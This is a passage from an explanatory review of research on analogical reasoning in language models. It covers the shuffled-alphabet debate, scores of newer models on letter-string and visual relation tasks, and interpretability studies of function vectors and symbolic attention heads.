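Hodel and West's problems were online before the training cutoff for this version of GPT-4, so Webb and colleagues repeated the test with a newly shuffled alphabet. They reported nearly identical results, which makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation.

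The errors made by GPT-4 with code also looked more human. In the published version, 38% of its wrong answers followed a valid alternative rule, compared with the 39% that Lewis and Mitchell had found for people. For instance, if x k l y w becomes x y l k w, the intended rule is to sort the letters, but "swap the second and fourth" also fits. The comparison is loose because Lewis and Mitchell's participants had solved different problems in different alphabets.

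"Did not differ detectably" is also weaker than it sounds, because the preprint's version of the test with code had only 120 problems, and a gap of several percentage points could have gone undetected. GPT-4 got 50 of them wrong, and its errors were spread very unevenly across problem types. It made one mistake in 20 successor problems like the one above, but failed all 20 problems that required replacing an out-of-place letter. Most of those failures followed an alternative rule. It also missed nine of the ten problems that extended a sequence by a gap of two, because it assumed a gap of one without running code to check. Webb and colleagues took this as further evidence that counting was the obstacle.

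### Is counting separate from the analogy?

Lewis and Mitchell rejected the premise. They argued that a solver can see what comes after b without working out that it is the sixth letter, and that the inventors of letter-string puzzles had deliberately kept arithmetic out of them. Solvers need only understand "next" and "previous" and apply them to the list in front of them. GPT-4 could do this, giving the next letter in a reordered alphabet correctly essentially every time, and the previous letter correctly 97% of the time even when one of the letters was out of its usual place.

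The two tests measure different things and used different versions of GPT-4, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the 10.8%. Finding the letter after n requires locating only n and reading on, while naming the distance between w and b requires locating both letters and comparing their positions. A solver has to compare positions to discover the rule, then find the next letter to apply it. GPT-4 may therefore have known what "next" meant in the new alphabet and still failed to notice that b was next to w.

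That saves part of the reply but raises a harder problem for it. Noticing that b comes right after w is noticing the relation, and working out relations is a central part of analogy in Lu and Holyoak's own models. Webb and colleagues treat counting as supplying the inputs to analogical reasoning. This is reasonable for a gap of two, since the ability to count to two has little to do with analogy, but it is much less clear that reading the list can be separated from seeing the relation when the letters are neighbours.

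Stevenson and colleagues' data also suggest that list-reading can't explain everything. They asked their four models for the letters one and two places before or after a given letter. Claude 3.5 did well on this test in all three alphabets, although its accuracy on the analogies fell from 68% to 46%. Llama did badly with symbols on both tests, as the counting explanation would predict. The researchers found that a weakness at moving two places could explain the models' trouble with one puzzle but not with the hardest one, which involved a step backwards.

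Another objection is that the code removed what made the task counterfactual. Once q a h v has become 12, 13, 14, 15, the puzzle is an ordinary number sequence of a kind that training data surely contains. Webb and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that people also solve unfamiliar problems by recasting them in familiar terms, and that the purpose of analogy is to use a familiar source to understand an unfamiliar target. GPT-4 received only the unfamiliar version and produced the conversion itself.

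This is a good answer to the claim that GPT-4 was reproducing similar puzzles, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 can reason directly about an unfamiliar order, as people apparently do. Looking up positions in a list is also one of the most common operations in programming, so GPT-4 may have applied a routine procedure that happened to suit the puzzle. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey of work in psychology and language processing, attributes the alphabet failures to problems with re-representation itself, along with retrieval and abstraction. If that is right, the code helped with part of analogical reasoning rather than with a separate skill.

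The results from the new alphabet and the control without code are strong evidence against retrieval in the narrow sense of reproducing answers to similar puzzles. They are compatible with a broader sense that includes recalling a general procedure and fitting it to a new case, but retrieval in that sense is hard to distinguish from human analogy.

Webb and colleagues, for their part, conceded that running code is not a human-like way to solve these puzzles, since people don't need a program to count a list. They also limited their conclusion to analogy and left open the possibility that approximate retrieval might explain what models do in other areas, such as logic.

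### Auxiliary task demands

In their reply, Webb and colleagues argued that AI researchers should follow psychologists in trying to design tests that avoid auxiliary task demands, which are skills a test requires but does not aim to measure. A young child may fail a reasoning test because the instructions are too long, and an animal may fail because it can't work the apparatus. The need for such tests may be greater with AI, because abilities that occur together in people may not do so in a system with a very different origin.

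The rule could excuse any failure if used carelessly, because every test requires some skill besides the one being studied, and a defender can always blame that skill afterward. To support such an explanation, researchers need to show separately that the model lacks the skill, and then that help with that skill alone restores performance. Webb and colleagues showed both for counting, although code may have helped with more than counting. In the 2023 study, they had blamed GPT-3's poor solution to the gumball problem on weak physical reasoning without a comparable test. Nobody has yet identified a missing skill that would explain the result for matrices with a moved blank, and GPT-4 could locate the blank, so for now that result counts as a failure of robustness.

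Successes should be interpreted with the same care as failures in which a counting problem can hide an ability, because a convenient format, such as that of the digit matrices, can make an ability look broader than it is.

### A replication and later models

Andrea Gregor de Varda, Chiara Saponaro and Marco Marelli reran three of the original experiments on Mixtral-8x7B, a model whose weights anyone can download, and published the results in 2025 as *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models: A Replication with Open-weights Alternatives*. They confirmed the original effects for digit matrices and for story analogies, where they used a larger set of problems. The letter-string result did not replicate, because Mixtral did not outperform people. GPT-3's advantage on this task, the most disputed one, may therefore have been specific to GPT-3.

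Newer models perform differently on shuffled alphabets. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five newer models the problems from the 2025 reply, 600 with each gap.

| | Gap of one | Gap of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning effort) | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
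| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

The people in Webb and colleagues' experiment had averaged 51.5% on problems with a gap of two, so four of the five models beat them. In the 2025 result, GPT-4 with code had therefore matched people who got about half of the harder problems right. GPT-5.4 solved 98% of the gap-of-one problems with an out-of-place letter, the type that GPT-4 with code had always failed. Several other models still did very poorly on that type. With a gap of two, Kimi-K3 solved 48% of them, GLM-5.3 7% and Qwen3.8-27B 3%.

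These scores are evidence against the claim that language models in general can't handle a reordered alphabet. They are consistent with Webb and colleagues' prediction that models would solve the puzzles once they could handle positions in a list, but also with a broader improvement in reasoning since GPT-4. Long and colleagues used a single shuffled alphabet, and the problems had been publicly available since before the 2025 reply, so some models may have trained on them. Accuracy alone can also substantially overestimate how well models reason abstractly about text, according to *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025). A stronger test would use a new alphabet for each problem and have the model state its rule as well as its answer.

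## Tests with images and inside the models, 2025 and 2026

Scores and errors can show that a model solves analogies, but they reveal little about how. In the 2023 study, Webb and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 forms representations of relations and whether it does anything like mapping. In the April 2024 preprint of their reply to critics, they wrote that a full account would have to "go beyond behavioral evaluations" and examine the mechanisms inside the models. They also suggested that analogy may itself underlie in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt with no change to its weights. The model has to work out what the examples have in common and apply that to a new case.

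Lu has since co-authored a behavioural study with images and a study of relations inside language models.

### Relations in pictures

In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025), Fu, Lee and colleagues, including Lu, began by testing DALL-E 3, an OpenAI model that generates pictures from text. They used 75 prompts with one relation each, such as "a tiger chasing a rabbit", generated ten pictures per prompt, and asked people which pictures matched. DALL-E 3 did better on every relation than the older DALL-E 2, which other researchers had tested on nearly the same prompts. For "on", "near" and "in", the average share of people who accepted a picture rose from below 40% to above 80%.

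The researchers then swapped the roles in 30 of the prompts, giving requests such as "a rabbit chasing a tiger". People accepted fewer of the pictures, especially for "chasing", "on" and "in". Swapping made almost no difference for "near" and "touching", where it doesn't change the meaning. Fu and colleagues thought DALL-E 3 did worse because the reversed scenes were rarer in its training data. To check, they used a GPT-3 model to estimate how probable the text of each prompt was. The correlation with people's acceptance was 0.09, so rarity measured this way explains less than 1% of the variation. DALL-E 3 also did poorly on most prompts that combined two relations, such as "a spoon tied to a box, with the box near a cylinder".

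The second half of the study compared people with vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. The test images contained simple outlined shapes, and a hidden rule separated positive from negative examples. In one problem, a small shape was inside a larger one in the positive images and outside it in the negative ones. GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open models received between one and nine labelled images and then classified a new one. The human data came from a 2023 experiment by Lee, Lu and Holyoak.

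People did better than all five models. Both people and models improved with more examples and did worse when the rule involved more shapes. With six shapes, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than guessing. People had the advantage of feedback after every answer, but neither interactive testing nor a request to reason step by step helped GPT-4. The two GPT-4 models also did worse than people on photographs, where the task was to distinguish, for example, riding a bicycle from doing something else with one.

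Fu and colleagues suspected that the models had trouble picking out many objects at once, not with relations as such. This resembles the argument about counting in the dispute over altered alphabets. Other studies give the explanation some support. Vision-language models also made mistakes when they only had to count objects or describe a crowded scene. In a 2024 study by Campbell and colleagues (Webb was an author of both that study and Fu's), models solved visual analogies when the researchers separated the objects for them, but not reliably when everything appeared in one image. Fu and colleagues did not try separating the objects in their own problems, so the explanation is plausible but untested there. Newer models have since replaced all of those in the study, so its scores are not evidence of what current models can do.

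### A model that learns visual concepts from a few examples

Lu's group also built a model for the same shape problems. *Few-Shot Learning of Visual Compositional Concepts through Probabilistic Schema Induction* (Lee, Webb and colleagues, 2025, with Lu as last author) starts from the idea that people learn such rules by comparing examples and keeping the structure the examples share, which psychologists call a schema.

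Probabilistic Schema Induction (PSI) represents each image as a network. The nodes are objects, and the edges contain values for seven relations, such as "inside", "touching" and "same shape". PSI maps the objects in each example onto those in the schema, one to one, and averages the matched parts. It measures the similarity between an image and a schema as

G = α · G_nodes + (1 − α) · G_edges

where G_nodes is the average similarity of matched objects and G_edges the average similarity of matched relations. PSI learns α from the examples, along with a weight for each relation and the mappings themselves, by minimising

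L = −G(positive) − G(negative) − G_nodes(between) + G_edges(between)

The first two terms reward similarity between each class's examples and its schema. The last two compare the two schemas and reward PSI for matching similar objects while finding relations that differ. PSI then assigns a new image to the class with the more similar schema.

On problems that depend on relations between pairs of objects, PSI's accuracy differed from people's by a root-mean-square average of about 5.3 percentage points as the number of examples grew. A simpler model that reduced each image to a single list of numbers differed by 8.1 points. When the researchers forced PSI to ignore the objects and use only relations, it solved more problems but matched people less well. They suggested that people, too, may rely partly on what the objects look like.

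The researchers gave PSI the relations in each picture, which they took from the program that drew the images and altered with a little noise. PSI therefore skipped the step that may have caused the vision-language models to fail. A version without any explicit relations, which compared patches of the image, came within 6.7 points of people, not much worse than full PSI. PSI also can't represent relations between relations, and neither can PAM, the group's earlier model of mapping. No version matched people well on problems that needed these higher-level relations, such as telling whether four shapes form a square. The study therefore gives some support to Lu's view that people rely on structured representations, but it provides little evidence about whether a network could learn them from pictures.

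### Finding a relation inside a language model

In *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-Tuned Function Vectors* (January 2026), Kang, Wu and Lu looked for relations inside four small open language models with at most eight billion parameters each: GPT-2, GPT-J, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1.

They built on a method that Todd and colleagues had published in 2023. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which carry out the self-attention operation side by side with different weights. To find the heads that carry "opposite of", the method starts with prompts that list pairs such as new : old and short : long, followed by a query word. It records each head's average activity, ā. It then shuffles the pairs so that the prompt no longer shows a consistent relation, puts ā back into one head at a time, and measures how much this helps:

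effect of a head = P(correct word | shuffled prompt, with ā) − P(correct word | shuffled prompt)

The method keeps the heads with the largest average effects, usually about ten. (The version of Llama 3.1 in this study has 1,024.) Adding up their average activity gives a function vector, a list of numbers that represents the relation:

v = Σ ā, summed over the selected heads

Adding v to the model's activity at a middle layer can make it answer "poor" when the prompt contains only "rich".

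Kang and colleagues then improved the vector by training it on a few more word pairs. They left the model's own weights alone and adjusted only the numbers in v, to minimise

loss = −log P(correct word | query word, v) + λ‖v‖

The second term discourages very large vectors. According to the paper, the researchers typically trained on about 20 pairs, but they used only ten for 79 of the relations. Extracting the original vectors took more pairs. The approach resembles BART, the group's 2019 model, which also combined knowledge from a large body of text with a few labelled examples.

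When the prompt contained only a query word, Llama 3.1 gave the expected answer 3% of the time on a set of 15 mostly simple relations. The score was low because nothing in the prompt indicated which relation the researchers wanted. Accuracy rose to 66% with the original function vectors and to 90% with the fine-tuned ones. Training worked better when it started from vectors taken from the model's own activity than when it started from random numbers. When the researchers converted the fine-tuned vector for singular and plural nouns back into words, "plural" was among the top five.

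### Combining vectors to solve an analogy

A new analogy may depend on a relation for which nobody has made a vector. Kang and colleagues therefore built one from 118 relations they already had. Take nose : scent :: antenna : ?, where the expected answer is "signal":

1. Add the vector for each relation z to the model in turn, give it "nose", and record the probability of "scent". A high probability suggests that z resembles the relation between the two words.
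2. Convert these 118 probabilities into a distribution p that adds up to one, using the softmax function.
3. Adjust the distribution to get a weight for each relation, w = A·p + b. The researchers had learned A and b from 2,430 other analogies.
4. Add up the weighted vectors, v_C = Σ w_z · v_z, and add the result to the model as it processes "antenna".

The researchers tested this on 40 "near" analogies, such as blindness : sight :: deafness : hearing, and 40 "far" ones, in which the second pair comes from a different subject, such as blindness : sight :: poverty : wealth. They also used the 374 SAT questions from the 2023 study. They counted an answer as correct if the expected word was among the model's five most probable words. Each cell below gives the model's accuracy unaided, then its accuracy with the combined vector.

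| | Near analogies | Far analogies | SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50.0% → 58.5% | 22.5% → 44.5% | 19.8% → 28.6% |
| GPT-J | 75.0% → 78.0% | 42.5% → 61.0% | 33.4% → 49.1% |
| Llama 2 | 77.5% → 74.5% | 60.0% → 74.5% | 51.9% → 56.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 87.5% → 85.0% | 57.5% → 74.0% | 52.7% → 58.8% |

The vector helped all four models on far analogies. The SAT gains for the two Llama models are less certain, because they are smaller than the reported variation between training runs (about nine points). Both Llama models also did slightly worse on near analogies. Kang and colleagues thought that simple word associations are enough to solve near analogies, and that the vector might make the models rely less on these associations.

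The scoring accepts only one answer per problem, even though the paper itself completes the poverty analogy with "wealth" in one place and "money" in another. But it is lenient about rank, since the right word can be the model's fifth choice. The SAT scores are not comparable with GPT-3's in 2023, because GPT-3 chose from a list of answers.

Kang and colleagues also compared the models with people's judgments of which word pairs have similar relations. People consider black : white more like happy : sad than like happy : joyful, for instance. The judgments came from two earlier experiments by Ichien, Lu and Holyoak. The table shows how strongly each model's internal activity correlated with them:

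| | Unaided | Original vectors | Fine-tuned vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, experiment 1 | .42 | .78 | .79 |
| GPT-J, experiment 2 | .61 | .67 | .83 |
| Llama 3.1, experiment 1 | .67 | .81 | .86 |
| Llama 3.1, experiment 2 | .62 | .65 | .75 |

The fine-tuned vectors gave the closest match in every case, but the researchers measured the activity just after adding them. If pairs with the same relation received the same vector, as the results suggest, that alone would make the activity for those pairs more alike. The unaided column is better evidence about the models themselves, and it shows moderate agreement with people.

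### Temporary and lasting learning

Kang and colleagues call the evidence on analogical reasoning in LLMs "mixed", citing both Lu's studies with Webb and Holyoak and the critiques by Lewis and Mitchell. This assessment is more guarded than the conclusions of the 2023 study and the 2025 reply, though they also end the paper by crediting LLMs with the capability to develop "human-like relational knowledge".

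It also says that models would still differ from people if their scores improved, because in-context learning is "transient" and its effects disappear with the prompt. People can keep what they learn from an analogy and use it on later problems. Webb and colleagues made the same point in 2023 about GPT-3 and the general's story, writing that the system "has learned nothing from processing the analogy".

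A function vector is a partial remedy, since researchers can save, improve and reuse it. But the researchers do all of this for the model, choosing the relations, supplying the labelled pairs and running the procedure that combines the vectors. A person who remembers the general's story needs no such help, although people often fail to notice that an old story is relevant.

### Does the unaided model use these vectors?

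A vector that improves a model's answers shows that the model can respond to the information in the vector, but not that it was already using that information. Similarly, a student who does better after a hint wasn't necessarily thinking along those lines before.

The case is strongest for the original vectors, which come from the model's own activity while it works through examples. It is weaker for the fine-tuned vectors, because training adjusts them to produce correct answers by any method that works. Kang and colleagues also built combined vectors without fine-tuning. These changed Llama 3.1's accuracy on far analogies from 57.5% to 62% or 56%, depending on whether the researchers used the learned adjustment in step 3, and slightly lowered its accuracy on the SAT questions. Most of this model's improvement therefore came from what the researchers added in training.

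A more direct test would be to switch off the relevant heads while the model solves an ordinary analogy and see whether it fails. Kang and colleagues didn't do this, but other researchers have done it on a simpler task.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Webb was the last author, and Lu was not involved. The model had to continue patterns of arbitrary words. For example, after "lamp river lamp" and "stone cup stone", it should continue "tree door" with "tree". This pattern is ABA, and other problems used ABB. Llama got 95% right.

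The researchers found three groups of attention heads, which work in sequence:

- In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the words in each example and mark whether the last one plays role A or role B.
- In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use the earlier examples to predict which role comes next.
- In late layers, "retrieval heads" find the word that has that role in the current example.

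To check that the early heads carry roles and not just words, the researchers used pairs of prompts such as "lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp". The last word is the same, but its role is A in one and B in the other. Copying the heads' activity from the first prompt to the second pushed Llama toward the answer that fits the first prompt's rule. Switching off the most important heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. The researchers had to switch off almost all of the least important heads in the same layers to get that result.

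The middle group was largely the same heads that produce function vectors (the two measures correlated at 0.82). This makes it more likely that function vectors, at least before fine-tuning, reflect something a model relies on. Yang and colleagues argued that their results are "strikingly at odds" with describing LLMs as approximate retrieval engines. Their argument is fair for this task, because arbitrary words leave little to retrieve. But the task involves only the relation "same as", which is much simpler than "causes" or the relations in a story. The heads' output also kept some trace of the particular words, so the roles were not fully abstract.

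Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used more meaningful material in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*. The models' main task was to name a concept from a description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 got 75% right after one example and 88% after 24. From the middle layers onward, a limited part of the model's activity kept the concepts in a stable arrangement, even when the examples changed. When the researchers corrupted the descriptions in the examples, the log-probability of the right word fell. Restoring only this part of the activity recovered about 91% of the drop.

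Removing that part made the model worse but didn't stop it from working, so the model probably has other ways to reach the answer. The effects were also clearer in larger models, so findings from the small ones that Kang and colleagues used may not generalise. Naming a concept is not an analogy problem, but Xu and colleagues found comparable effects in simple relational tasks such as finding opposites.

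### Where the mechanisms come from

In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu suggested that GPT-3's ability might come from its large and varied training data, and pointed to features of the transformer that could help. Li and Webb (2026) tested both ideas in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* by training small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. To see whether a network represented the rule abstractly, they changed its internal activity from the average for one rule to the average for the other, then measured how often its answer switched to match, which they called the flip rate.

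The flip rate depended heavily on how varied the training data was. When the networks first reached 95% accuracy, the flip rate was 5% for those trained with 100 different words and close to 100% for those trained with 500 or more. Using ten rules instead of two raised the flip rate to 95% even with 100 words. High flip rates did not depend on the transformer's special features. The rate stayed at 100% when Li and Webb removed the separation between queries, keys and values, which the 2023 study had linked to variable binding. A plain network with no attention also reached 100%, though it took about twice as long to learn the task.

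Li and Webb trained some networks on data in which each word always played the same role. These networks scored almost perfectly on new problems of the same kind, but their flip rate was near zero. Those with a small vocabulary failed when the researchers reversed the words' roles. Ordinary test scores, which measure only behaviour, would not have distinguished them from networks that had learned the rule.

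The small networks reproduced only the first of the three stages found in Llama. They inferred the rule with similar heads but applied it differently, so the findings about training data mainly concern how a network learns to recognise a rule. Li and Webb suspect that the other two stages require a greater variety of rules, but they have not yet tested this.
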